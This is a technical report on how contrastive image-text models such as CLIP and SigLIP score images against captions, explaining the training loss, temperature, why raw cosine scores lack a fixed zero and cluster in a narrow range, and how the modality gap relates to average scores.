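# Calibration, score range and the modality gap in contrastive image-text similarity

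## How a contrastive image-text model scores an image against a caption

A contrastive image-text model consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, or vector, called an embedding. The cosine of the angle between the two embeddings serves as a score for how well the text fits the image. Before any rescaling, this cosine is the *raw score*. The best-known contrastive image-text model is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Researchers use its scores to search photo collections, filter training data, evaluate captions and train other models.

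### Two encoders and a dot product

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP from scratch on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the web. They first tried training a network to predict the exact words of each text, but it learned slowly because the text people write alongside images varies so much. Matching each image to its whole text is an easier task. In their comparison, a model trained this way learned to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a standard test set, about four times as efficiently as the same model trained to predict words.

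The image encoder is either a ResNet, which is a convolutional network, or a Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. Most of the measurements below use ViT-B/32, which takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into a grid of 7 by 7 patches. The text encoder is also a Transformer and takes at most 76 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each encoder ends with a linear map into a shared space, which has 512 dimensions for ViT-B/32. OpenAI trained eight pairs of encoders, each with its own shared space. In this report, *encoder version* means one trained pair.

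The two encoders process their inputs independently, so a search engine can embed a million photographs once, store the vectors, and embed only the query at search time.

The model scales every vector to length one, so that only direction counts. With $v$ for the scaled image embedding and $t$ for the scaled text embedding, the raw score is

$$s(v,t) = v \cdot t = \sum_{k} v_k t_k$$

that is, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. For vectors of length one this dot product equals the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at a right angle, −1 if they point in opposite directions.

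### The table of scores and the loss

The model trains on batches of $N$ images, each with its own caption. For each batch, it computes the raw score of every image with every caption, which gives a table with $N$ rows and $N$ columns. The $N$ cells on the diagonal hold the *matched pairs*, an image with its own caption, and the other $N^2 - N$ cells hold the *mismatched pairs*, an image with another image's caption. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each table had just over a billion cells, nearly all of them mismatched. Nobody checked that the mismatched captions were wrong, so if a batch contains two photographs of a dog on a beach, each photograph's caption counts as a mismatch for the other.

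The loss, which the literature calls InfoNCE, is the average of two parts. In the notation of Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, with the letters changed to match those above, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{I \to T} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(v_i \cdot t_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(v_i \cdot t_j/\tau)}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{T \to I} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(v_i \cdot t_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(v_j \cdot t_i/\tau)}$$

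$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathcal{L}_{I \to T} + \mathcal{L}_{T \to I}\right)$$

Each fraction is a softmax, which turns $N$ scores into $N$ positive numbers that sum to one and so can be treated as probabilities. The image-to-text part uses a row of the table to estimate which of the $N$ captions came with a given image. The text-to-image part uses a column to estimate which of the $N$ images came with a given caption. The loss is small when the correct match gets a probability near one in both directions. The two directions can give different results for the same pair. For example, "a dog" may be the best caption in the batch for one photograph, while another photograph fits "a dog" better.

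Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2025), in *A Mathematical Perspective On Contrastive Learning*, describe the same thing in terms of probability, with the encoders defining two conditional distributions, text given image and image given text. Searching with the model then means picking the most probable match from one of them. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) still gives the formula unchanged as CLIP's objective. Some later models use a different one, including SigLIP, which treats each cell of the table as a separate yes-or-no question and adds a learned bias.

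The symbol $\tau$ is the *temperature*, the number by which the model divides each cosine to get a *logit* before it computes the loss. Radford and colleagues started the temperature at 0.07 and let training adjust it, but kept it from falling below 0.01 because training became unstable if the multiplier $1/\tau$ went above 100. Liang and colleagues give its final value as 0.01, the minimum allowed.

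Suppose one image has cosine similarities of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.18 with three captions. At a temperature of 0.07, the softmax gives them probabilities of about 52, 39 and 9 percent. At 0.01, the logits are 30, 28 and 18, and the probabilities become 88 percent, 12 percent and about five in a million. A low temperature therefore turns small differences in cosine similarity into large differences in the probabilities used to compute the loss. Each caption's probability also depends on the other captions. At 0.01, removing the 0.28 caption raises the probability of the 0.30 caption from 88 to more than 99.99 percent, although its cosine similarity is unchanged.

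CLIP's example code includes the factor of 100, which can confuse people. In *Why is Cosine Similarity Scaled for Zero-Shot Image Classifcation?*, a post on the project's discussion board, rsorbello asked whether it was there to reverse the scaling to length one. A reply explained that it is instead the learned multiplier, one over the temperature. Many papers also multiply cosines by 100 just to make them easier to read, so a "30" in a table of results usually means a cosine of 0.30.

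### Typical values

Waheed and An (2025) provide a clean comparison of matched and mismatched pairs in *Image Embedding Sampling Method for Diverse Captioning*, a paper about their captioning system, HBoP. They used ViT-B/32 to score human captions, HBoP's captions for the right images, and HBoP's captions shuffled onto the wrong images. The images came from the test sets of COCO and Flickr30k, two public collections of everyday photographs with human-written captions. The averages below are their figures divided by 100, which assumes that they printed cosines times 100, as the size of the numbers suggests.

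| Captions scored | COCO (5,000 images) | Flickr30k (1,000 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people for this image | 0.303 | 0.309 |
| Written by HBoP for this image | 0.291 | 0.285 |
| Written by HBoP for another image | 0.178 | 0.175 |

The last two rows matter most because the same system wrote both sets of captions, so differences in style cannot explain the drop. Moving a caption to the wrong photograph lowers the score by about 0.11. The average human caption on COCO lies about 72 degrees from its image and the average wrong one about 80 degrees, both closer to a right angle than to the 0 degrees of perfect alignment.

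Individual scores spread around these averages. In Waheed and An's plots, captions written for the image mostly score between 0.20 and 0.40, so the weakest matched pairs come close to the mismatched average. In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) found that ViT-B/32 scores across four collections of images and candidate captions ranged from roughly zero to roughly 0.4, with no negative cosines. Other measurements of matched pairs agree fairly well. *Modest-Align* (2025) reports a mean of 0.305 for COCO and values clustered around 0.3 for three other datasets. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) reports a COCO mean of 0.334 with a variance of 0.005, or a standard deviation of about 0.07.

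A caption from a random other photograph is easy to tell from the right one because it usually describes something else. The gap in scores shrinks when the wrong text nearly fits the image. *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* (2022) compared images with descriptions of object classes, one right and the rest wrong. The average cosine over all pairs was 0.20, and the histograms for right and wrong descriptions overlapped widely. The median margin, meaning the right description's score minus the highest score among the wrong ones, was 0.005. At a temperature of 0.01, that is half a logit, or odds of about 1.6 to 1 in favor of the right description.

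None of these numbers holds for contrastive models in general. *Variational Adapter for Cross-modal Similarity Representation* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP on COCO and then scored all 125 million image-caption combinations in the COCO test set. Negative cosines were common after this fine-tuning, with a mean of −0.04 for the contrastive loss and −0.06 for a sigmoid loss, and a standard deviation between 0.09 and 0.10 for both. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) also reports an average near zero between COCO images and captions, without any fine-tuning. This conflicts with the 0.178 in the table, most likely because the encoder versions differ.

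The released ViT-B/32's scores cover only a small part of the cosine range, which runs from −1 to 1, even though the training loss rewards high cosines on the diagonal of the table and low ones everywhere else. After 32 passes over 400 million pairs, a caption written for the image has a cosine of 0.30, a caption for an unrelated image has a cosine of 0.18, and almost no scores are near 1 or below 0.

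### Ranking captions, ranking images, and grading one pair

How much this matters depends on how people use the score. They use it in three ways, and an *offset*, a part of the score that does not depend on how well the image and caption match, can interfere with these uses.

Ranking captions for one image means comparing scores along a row of the table. CLIP classifies images this way, using the class names as captions. If a photograph scores 0.05 higher with every text, the order of the captions stays the same. But if a caption scores higher with every image, it can outrank captions that fit the image better. Hessel and colleagues tested how well the score ranks pairs of captions. A correct human caption scored higher than a human caption that was wrong for the image in 99.3 percent of cases. When the wrong caption was a correct one with a single noun phrase swapped (such as "bicycle" for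 "motorcycle"), the figure was 87.2 percent. Between two correct human captions, the score agreed with the majority of human raters only 56.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Searching for images with a caption means ranking the scores in one column. An offset shared by all of the caption's scores doesn't affect this ranking, but offsets that differ between images can distort it. The usual measure for ranking in either direction is Recall@K, the share of queries for which the right partner is among the K highest scores. Weng, Martin and colleagues (2026) used it in *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* to test 22 image-text models on near misses. They gave every COCO image the caption of a similar image, and two annotators checked a sample of the substitutes. On the 195 pairs where both annotators judged the substitute wrong, the median model ranked the original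 partner first in 56 percent of searches and the substitute first in 2.5 percent, averaged over the two search directions. The substitute still reached the top ten in about 30 percent of searches. The order near the top is therefore informative, but a user who reads down the results will find many plausible wrong answers.

Neither kind of ranking shows where the good results stop. *CLIPping the Limits* (2024) reports this problem in searching driving images by text description. The range of cosine values changed with the query, so no fixed cut-off could work. The method has to estimate a cut-off for each query from the distribution of its scores.

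Treating a single score as a grade requires the strongest assumptions about what the score means. A reader might see 0.31 for one pair and 0.27 for another, with a different image and a different caption, and conclude that the first pair fits better or that both pass a threshold of 0.25. No offset cancels in that comparison, and the training loss doesn't compare cells that share neither a row nor a column. The captions in *FINEMATCH* (2024) contain deliberate mismatches with their images, yet their scores average between 0.30 and 0.35, as high as those of the correct human captions in the table above. The images differ, so the comparison is loose, but a score of 0.32 clearly doesn't guarantee that a caption is free of errors.

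A single score still carries some information. Hessel and colleagues compared scores with 17,000 expert judgements on a four-point scale, across thousands of different images, and got a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.51, better than any earlier metric in their comparison. But a rank correlation only measures whether higher scores tend to go with higher grades, not which grade a score of 0.30 corresponds to. That depends on *calibration*, the agreement between a score and a stated quantity such as the average human grade or the probability of a match.

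Much of the score's practical use is in grading individual image-text pairs. People who assemble training data score each image with its text and sort or discard pairs by the result. *AlignGPT* (2024), for instance, grades a multimodal language model's pre-training pairs by CLIP similarity, on the grounds that higher-scoring texts describe their images more completely. The score is also widely used for evaluation. Hessel and colleagues' CLIPScore, a rescaled version of the raw score, rates machine-written captions without human reference captions. *Are metrics measuring what they should?* (2022) notes how quickly CLIP also spread to image and video retrieval and to image generation, where the same cosine can measure how well a generated picture fits its prompt. The score can also serve as a training signal. Hessel and colleagues suggested it as a reward for caption generators in 2021, and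 *Distinctive Image Captioning via CLIP Guided Group Optimization* (2022) used ViT-B/32 to guide a captioner towards captions that set an image apart from a group of similar ones. This last method is close to ranking because it compares one caption across several images, whereas a data filter with one cut-off for millions of unrelated pairs depends entirely on each pair's score.

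## What a raw cosine value measures, and why the values lie close together

Discarding every image-text pair that scores below 0.28 treats the cosine as a measurement with a fixed unit and a fixed zero. CLIP's training fixes the unit but not the zero. We can see why by supposing that the encoders could assign any score to any pair, and finding which scores would minimize the training loss.

### The scores that minimise the loss

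Write $p(x,y)$ for the probability that image $x$ and text $y$ occur together as a pair in the training data, and $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ for the probability of each on its own. *Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) is the logarithm of how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y) = \ln\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = \ln\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}$$

Suppose a text accompanies one web image in 100,000 overall, but one in 100 among images like the given one. The ratio is 1,000, so the PMI is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats (the unit of the natural logarithm). Each extra nat multiplies the ratio by about 2.72. A PMI of zero means the image and text occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, and a negative PMI means they occur together less often.

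The central result is that CLIP's loss reaches its minimum when the logit equals the PMI plus a constant. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, state it for the symmetric loss, building on earlier work. They replace the logit with an arbitrary function $g(x,y)$ and let the batch grow without limit, so that the sum over the captions in a batch becomes an average over all captions. Apart from a term that depends only on the batch size, the image-to-text half of the loss is then

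$$\mathcal{L}_{I \to T} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}\left[\ln \frac{\exp g(x,y)}{\mathbb{E}_{p(y')}\left[\exp g(x,y')\right]}\right]$$

The outer average runs over matched pairs. In the denominator, the caption $y'$ comes from the whole collection, regardless of the image.

The minimum is easier to find after one change of notation. Multiply the fraction by $p(y)$ and call the result $q(y\mid x)$:

$$q(y\mid x) = \frac{p(y)\,\exp g(x,y)}{\mathbb{E}_{p(y')}\left[\exp g(x,y')\right]}$$

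This is never negative and sums to one over all captions, so it is a probability distribution: the captions that the scores predict for image $x$. In terms of $q$, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{I \to T} = -\,I(X;Y) + \mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,q(y\mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here $I(X;Y)$ is the mutual information, the average PMI of matched pairs. It depends on the data alone, so no choice of scores can change it. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution lies from the true one. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. The loss is therefore smallest when $q(y\mid x) = p(y\mid x)$, which means

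$$g(x,y) = \mathrm{PMI}(x,y) + a(x)$$

where $a(x)$ is the logarithm of the denominator. It can differ from image to image but is the same for every caption of one image. The text-to-image half gives $g(x,y) = \mathrm{PMI}(x,y) + b(y)$ by the same steps, with a term that can differ from caption to caption. Both halves reach their minimum together only if $a(x) = b(y)$ for every image and caption that can occur together. As long as chains of such pairs link the whole collection, both terms must equal a single constant $C$. Since the logit is the raw score divided by the temperature, the ideal raw score is

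$$s(x,y) = \tau\,\big(\mathrm{PMI}(x,y) + C\big)$$

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) makes a similar argument for contrastive learning on a single kind of data. One direction alone again leaves each item with its own offset, which symmetry reduces to a constant.

PMI depends on which texts people put next to which images on the web, which is related to accurate description but not the same. If a stock agency prints its slogan under all its photographs and nobody else uses that slogan, the slogan has a high PMI with those photographs without describing any of them. A precise description that people rarely write can also have a high PMI, because the formula divides by the text's overall probability, $p(y)$. For the same reason, PMI can never exceed $-\ln p(y)$, so generic captions have a lower ceiling than specific ones.

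The constant $C$ also matters when a user grades single pairs, for example by comparing the score of image 1 and caption 1 with the score of image 2 and caption 2. The loss never compares these two cells of the table directly, but it compares both with the cell for image 1 and caption 2, one along a row and the other down a column. With ideal scores, these two steps would make the user's comparison valid. Real encoders only approximate the ideal scores, and an error in either step carries over to the comparison. Even with ideal scores, the higher-scoring pair would have the higher PMI, but not necessarily the better caption.

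### A unit without a zero

Nothing in the derivation determines $C$. The same freedom exists in an ordinary finite batch. Add any number $c$ to every logit in the table, and each softmax stays as it was:

$$\frac{e^{g_{ii}+c}}{\sum_j e^{g_{ij}+c}} = \frac{e^{c}\,e^{g_{ii}}}{e^{c}\sum_j e^{g_{ij}}} = \frac{e^{g_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{g_{ij}}}$$

The same cancellation happens in the columns. A model with matched pairs at 0.30 and mismatched pairs at 0.18 has exactly the same loss as one with 0.80 and 0.68, or 0.05 and −0.07. A cosine of zero therefore does not mark the point where image and text are unrelated, and a cosine of 0.30 does not mean that a caption is 30 percent right. Because the loss does not fix the offset, it is also less surprising that random COCO pairs score near 0.18 in one CLIP measurement and near zero in another.

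An offset added to all of one image's scores cancels in the softmax over that image's row, but it raises the image's share of the softmax in every column, including those of captions that belong to other images. The symmetric loss therefore penalises the offset, whereas a loss with only the image-to-text half would not.

The temperature sets the scale for differences between cosines. At a temperature of 0.01, a difference of 0.01 corresponds to one nat, and a difference of about 0.007 doubles the ratio. On COCO, Waheed and An found that captions scored 0.113 lower when shuffled than when paired with the right photographs. If CLIP's logits were exactly PMI plus a constant, that gap would be 11.3 nats. Relative to chance, a caption would then occur with its own photograph about 80,000 times as often, on geometric average, as with a random one.

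### How much spread a low loss requires

CLIP multiplies cosines by 100 before the softmax, which explains much of the narrow range. A right caption at 0.30 is then 12 nats ahead of a wrong one at 0.18, so its probability is almost 1 if those are the only two captions. In CLIP's training batches, each image had 32,767 wrong captions, and if all of them scored 0.18, the right caption's probability would still be about 0.83.

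In general, let $\Delta$ be the lead of the right caption over $n$ equally good rivals. Then

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + n\,e^{-\Delta/\tau}}, \qquad \Delta = \tau\left[\ln n + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

The next table gives the lead that the right caption needs against 32,767 rivals.

| Temperature | Lead for a probability of 0.5 | Lead for a probability of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 15.0 |
| 0.07 (CLIP's starting value) | 0.73 | 1.05 |
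| 0.01 (CLIP's final value) | 0.104 | 0.150 |

Two cosines can differ by at most 2, so at a temperature of 1 the model could never pick the right caption out of such a batch with any confidence. At 0.07, the right caption's cosine would have to lead its rivals' by much of that range. At 0.01, a lead of about 0.10 gives the right caption even odds, and a lead of 0.15 makes it nearly certain to be picked. Doubling the number of rivals in the batch raises the required lead by only 0.007.

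Training also has less effect on the lead once it is large enough. The derivative of the image-to-text loss with respect to the right caption's logit is $-(1-p)$. In the example above, its magnitude falls from about 0.17 at a lead of 0.12 to about 0.01 at a lead of 0.15. Raising the right caption's cosine to 0.90 would be possible but would barely reduce the loss.

Unit vectors can have a wider spread of cosines than CLIP's embeddings do. *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2025) uses an inequality that holds for any set of unit vectors. For a large set whose matched cosines average 0.30, it allows the mismatched cosines to average as low as −0.35. CLIP's mismatched cosines on COCO average about 0.18, far above that limit.

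In practice, the wrong captions do not all have the same score. Suppose their scores follow a bell curve centered on 0.18 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The average of their exponentials is then about seven times as large as if they all scored 0.18, and the right caption's probability falls from 0.83 to about 0.40. Most of the remaining loss comes from the few wrong captions that nearly fit the image, so training works mainly on those. Most other wrong captions already score so much lower than the right one that lowering their scores further would reduce the loss very little.

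All of this depends on a low temperature, and CLIP's temperature fell to the lowest value that Radford and colleagues allowed. Gui, Ma and Ma (2025), in *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables*, describe an idealised case in which the temperature would keep falling. If the two encoders can map matched items to exactly the same continuous representation, the mutual information is infinite, the loss has no finite minimum, and the best temperature tends to zero. In their simulation with two sets of 20-dimensional vectors that shared two coordinates, the temperature approached zero and the matched similarities gathered close to one.

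Photographs and captions do not match this ideal case, since CLIP's matched pairs have cosines of around 0.30. Still, the simulation suggests why training might push the temperature down to the minimum that OpenAI set for numerical stability. If so, the ratio of one nat per 0.01 of cosine is partly an engineering choice. Experiments that vary the temperature provide evidence about how this choice affects the embeddings.

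### Sigmoids and the missing threshold

Several labels can be right at once, so people often want a separate yes-or-no probability for each. A softmax cannot provide this because its probabilities must add up to one. The obvious alternative is the sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns one number into a probability between zero and one.

In *Get well adjusted confidence scores from similarity of CLIP encodings*, a Hugging Face forum post, a user describes using CLIP similarity to score labels such as "elephant", "tiger" and "giraffe". Right labels scored around 0.56 and wrong ones around 0.54, which made it hard to choose a threshold. The user had hoped for values like 0.95 and 0.05.

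A sigmoid applied to the bare cosine gives 0.574 for a cosine of 0.30 and 0.545 for a cosine of 0.18. Even a perfect cosine of 1 would give only 0.73. Multiplying by 100 first does not help, because the sigmoids of 30 and 18 are both practically 1. Separating the two scores also requires subtracting a threshold from each cosine before multiplying. With a threshold of 0.24, the inputs become 6 and −6, and the sigmoid gives 0.998 and 0.002. But 0.24 is just the midpoint of the two example scores. CLIP's training does not provide a threshold, because the constant that would determine it cancels out of the loss.

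SigLIP, the Google DeepMind model that treats each cell of the batch table as a yes-or-no question, uses the sigmoid during training. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, chose this loss mainly for efficiency. A softmax needs the sum over a whole row or column, while the sigmoid loss can process each pair independently, which saves memory and makes it easier to split a large batch across many chips. The logit is

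$$z(x,y) = t\,s(x,y) + b$$

where $t$ is a learned scale, equal to one over the temperature, and $b$ is a learned bias. (The paper's printed formula has the opposite sign for $b$ from its pseudocode. The starting value below fits the pseudocode, so that convention applies here.) The loss is the sum of $-\ln\sigma(z)$ over the matched cells and $-\ln\sigma(-z)$ over the mismatched cells, divided by the number of images.

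The ideal logit follows from Bayes' rule. In a batch of $N$ pairs, each matched cell comes with $N-1$ mismatched ones. A given image and text occur in a matched cell in proportion to $p(x,y)$, and in mismatched cells in proportion to $(N-1)\,p(x)\,p(y)$. The log-odds that they are a match are therefore

$$z(x,y) = \ln\frac{p(x,y)}{(N-1)\,p(x)\,p(y)} = \mathrm{PMI}(x,y) - \ln(N-1)$$

With 32,768 pairs in the batch, the last term is 10.4. This time the logits have no free constant, because adding a number to all of them changes the predicted probabilities and raises the loss above its minimum.

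Zhai and colleagues start training with $t = 10$ and $b = -10$. Without the bias, cosines near zero would give every cell a probability of about one half, although only one cell in 32,768 is a match. The loss per image would be about 22,700, and the first training steps would mostly correct this imbalance. With a bias of −10, cosines near zero give a probability of about 0.000045, which is close to the true share of matches, 0.000031. The starting loss per image is then about 11.5.

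The cosine, however, still has no fixed zero. If every cosine rises by $\delta$ and the bias falls by $t\delta$, all logits stay the same. Under the ideal solution the cosine is

$$s(x,y) = \frac{\mathrm{PMI}(x,y) - \ln(N-1) - b}{t}$$

and training can settle on different combinations of $b$ and cosine level. At the starting values, the logit is zero only when the cosine equals 1. Bangachev and colleagues give $t \approx 117.8$ and $b \approx -12.9$ as the learned values for one trained model with 384-pixel images. They label it SigLIP 2 but cite a 2023 reference for it, so the values may belong to the original SigLIP. With these values, the logit is zero at a cosine of about 0.11.

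In the same paper, Bangachev and colleagues show how the level varies in practice by scoring the 50,000 ImageNet validation images against the 1,000 ImageNet class names with eight original SigLIP models. Three of the models illustrate this variation.

| SigLIP model | Mean cosine, right label | Mean cosine, wrong label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 224-pixel images | 0.095 | −0.031 | 0.126 |
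| Large, 256-pixel images | 0.102 | −0.036 | 0.138 |
| So400m (the largest), 384-pixel images | 0.138 | −0.002 | 0.139 |

The last two models separate right and wrong labels by almost the same amount, but their cosines differ by about 0.035, or about 4 nats at a scale near 118. All eight differences between right and wrong labels lie between 0.125 and 0.14, close to the 0.113 to 0.125 that separates right from wrong captions on COCO for CLIP ViT-B/32. But CLIP's cosines are much higher overall, and even its wrong captions, at 0.178, score higher than SigLIP's right labels. The comparison is rough because class names and full captions are different kinds of text, but the pattern is what one would expect if training controls the differences between cosines and does not fix their overall level.

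A SigLIP user can recover a probability by applying the model's own scale and bias to the cosine and then taking the sigmoid. That probability refers to the training batch, where matches are very rare. If the learned values above belong to the original Base model for 384-pixel images, its average cosine of 0.097 for correct ImageNet labels gives a logit of −1.5 and a probability of about 18 percent. The starting odds in a batch of 32,768 are one to 32,767, so this score raises the odds of a match by a factor of about 7,000. Someone choosing between ten plausible labels starts from quite different odds, so the 18 percent figure does not apply to that choice.

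Many users discard SigLIP's probability. *BiCLIP* (2026) describes the usual way of classifying images with SigLIP, which is to apply a softmax to the logits of all candidate classes. The bias is the same for every class, so it cancels, and only the differences between logits affect the result, as with CLIP.

Driving the sigmoid loss to zero still requires one cut-off that separates the scores of matched and mismatched pairs across the whole table, as Bangachev and colleagues show. CLIP's loss does not impose this constraint, and an image-to-text softmax loss can reach zero with a different cut-off for every image. *Analysis of Using Sigmoid Loss for Contrastive Learning* (2024) began the study of which embeddings minimise the sigmoid loss.

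### Can a bounded cosine represent PMI?

PMI has no lower limit, while a cosine must lie between −1 and 1. Bizeul, Schölkopf and Allen (2024), in *A Probabilistic Model behind Self-Supervised Learning*, argue from this mismatch that contrastive models do not need to learn PMI. Their detailed argument covers models that learn from images alone, where each matched pair is two altered versions of the same image, for instance cropped or recoloured.

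If altered versions of different images never coincide, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) is minus infinity for every mismatched pair. For a matched pair it is roughly the logarithm of the number of images in the dataset, which Bizeul and colleagues put at 5 to 10 nats for typical datasets. A cosine cannot cover that range, but the dot product of unnormalised vectors can. Yet models trained with the cosine perform better. Bizeul and colleagues conclude that training pushes matched pairs towards a cosine of 1 and mismatched pairs as far apart as possible, rather than making the cosine approximate the PMI.

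The argument compares PMI with the cosine before division by the temperature, but in CLIP that division widens the range enough to represent the PMI values. At a temperature of 0.01, a cosine between −1 and 1 becomes a logit between −100 and 100. Even if each of CLIP's 400 million training pairs consisted of an image and a text that occurred nowhere else, the PMI of a matched pair would be ln 400,000,000, or 19.8 nats. Representing that value requires a cosine only 0.20 higher than the one that represents a PMI of zero.

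The objection is stronger for Bizeul and colleagues' own experiments, where they trained SimCLR, a contrastive model for images, at a temperature of 0.7. At that temperature, the logits can differ by at most 2.9 nats, so the most likely partner can be only about 17 times as likely as the least likely one.

CLIP's scores cannot reach minus infinity either, but this has little practical effect. If all 32,767 wrong captions were 30 nats behind the right one, their combined weight would be about three billionths of its weight, and lowering their scores further would not noticeably change the loss. Training therefore hardly distinguishes between a caption that is very unlikely for an image and one that is impossible, so the scores of clearly unrelated pairs are probably a poor guide to PMI.

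Bizeul and colleagues also point out that better estimates of mutual information have not led to better representations, and that some successful methods use no mismatched pairs. These are good reasons to doubt that PMI explains why the embeddings are useful for other tasks, but they do not show what the score of a model trained with CLIP's loss approximates.

A more serious limit comes from the number of dimensions. Each score is a dot product of two vectors with $d$ entries, so in a table of the scores of $N$ images with $N$ captions, every column is a weighted sum of the same $d$ columns of numbers. The table therefore has rank at most $d$. Uesaka and colleagues note that the free constant adds at most one to this, which makes the limit 513 for ViT-B/32, with its 512 dimensions. A table of true PMI values for millions of varied images and captions may well have a much higher rank, and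 then no setting of the encoders can reproduce it exactly. Dividing the scores by a smaller temperature does not help, because scaling a table does not change its rank.

Separating matched pairs from mismatched ones is much easier than giving every pair exactly the right score. Bangachev and colleagues prove that the number of matched pairs that unit vectors can separate from mismatched ones by a given margin grows exponentially with the dimension. If every matched pair must score at least 0.30 and every mismatched pair at most 0.18, the leading term of their lower bound allows more than $10^{100}$ pairs in 512 dimensions. A model can therefore have more than enough dimensions to find the right caption, even though its exact scores, especially for partly fitting captions, are compromises.

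Uesaka and colleagues tried to loosen the rank limit. Their model represents each image or text as a set of weighted vectors and compares the sets with a nonlinear function. They trained it on 12 million image-text pairs and then fitted simple classifiers to the image embeddings. Across 13 datasets, the better of two versions averaged 79.1 percent accuracy, compared with 77.9 percent for a standard CLIP model trained on the same data.

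A control experiment on a smaller collection of 3 million pairs makes it doubtful that the rank limit was the main obstacle. A version that kept the weighted sets but compared them with an ordinary dot product was slightly more accurate than the nonlinear version at classifying images from text prompts (27.3 versus 27.0 percent). The nonlinear version was more accurate with fitted classifiers (68.2 versus 67.4 percent). Both comparisons measure classification accuracy, not how far individual scores lie from the PMI.

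## How the separation of image and text embeddings enters the score

The overall level of CLIP's scores, which the loss does not fix, depends on where the image and text vectors lie as groups. The two groups occupy separate regions of the shared space, and researchers call this separation the *modality gap*.

### The gap and the average score

Let $\bar v$ be the mean of all image embeddings in a collection and $\bar t$ the mean of all text embeddings. Liang and colleagues define the gap as the difference between the two:

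$$G = \bar v - \bar t$$

The measured length $\|G\|$ was 0.82 for 5,000 image-caption pairs from COCO. For comparison, two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.30, typical of a matched pair, are 1.18 apart.

Squaring the length of $G$ gives

$$\|G\|^2 = \|\bar v\|^2 + \|\bar t\|^2 - 2\,\bar v\cdot\bar t$$

Each term on the right is an average of cosines. The dot product of two means equals the average of all dot products between the members of the two groups, so $\bar v\cdot\bar t$ is the average raw score over the whole table of images and captions. With 5,000 images, nearly every cell of that table holds a mismatched pair. Likewise, $\|\bar v\|^2$ is the average cosine between two images, and $\|\bar t\|^2$ the average cosine between two captions. (These averages include each item's cosine of 1 with itself, which adds at most 0.0002 here.) Rearranging gives

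$$\text{average image-text cosine} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{average image-image} + \text{average text-text} - \|G\|^2\right)$$

Suppose the average cosine within each modality is 0.52. The squared gap is 0.67, so the average image-text cosine is (0.52 + 0.52 − 0.67)/2, or about 0.18. That is close to Waheed and An's 0.178 for mismatched COCO pairs.

The 0.52 is only illustrative. Liang and colleagues measured averages of 0.47 for images and 0.51 for captions in CLIP, which would give an average score of 0.15. But the final layers they list do not include the linear map into the shared space, so their averages may be for vectors from an earlier stage than the ones CLIP compares.

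The gap alone does not determine the average score. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* reports average cosines on COCO of around 0.3 within each modality and near zero between images and captions. The formula then gives a gap of about 0.77, not far from 0.82. But a random caption scores about zero in these measurements and about 0.18 in those with the 0.82 gap, because the two sets differ in how tightly each modality clusters around its own mean.

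### What the gap does not measure

That clustering is a separate property, which Liang and colleagues call a narrow cone. If unrelated images have an average cosine of 0.52, their vectors point roughly the same way. A gap requires at least one such cone, because if the vectors of both modalities were spread evenly in all directions, both means would be zero. But two narrow cones can point in the same direction and have no gap. In the example above, if the two means coincided and the averages within each modality stayed at 0.52, the average image-text cosine would also be 0.52. Matched pairs might then score 0.64 instead of 0.30, without scoring any further above mismatched pairs.

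The gap also doesn't directly measure how well a model ranks matched pairs. Shuffling the captions among the images destroys every match but leaves both means, and therefore the gap, unchanged.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning*, measured both properties for nine released models on 5,000 COCO images with up to five captions each. The table shows five of these models. Its fourth column is calculated from the gap and the cosine between the means, assuming the two means are equally long. If their lengths differ, the average score is lower than the value shown.

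| Model | Gap | Cosine between the two means | Average score if the means are equally long | Images with a right caption ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-Core-L-14-336 | 0.854 | 0.097 | 0.04 | 74.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.849 | 0.237 | 0.11 | 48.0% |
| ViT-H-14 | 0.697 | 0.048 | 0.01 | 66.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.670 | 0.604 | 0.34 | 49.8% |
| ViT-bigG-14 | 0.598 | 0.384 | 0.11 | 67.0% |

The first two models have almost the same gap, but one finds a correct caption for 74 percent of the images and the other for 48 percent. ViT-H-14 and ResNet-101 also have similar gaps, but the one with the much lower average score ranks captions better. Across all nine models, Cai and colleagues found that better retrieval often went with a smaller gap, with clear exceptions.

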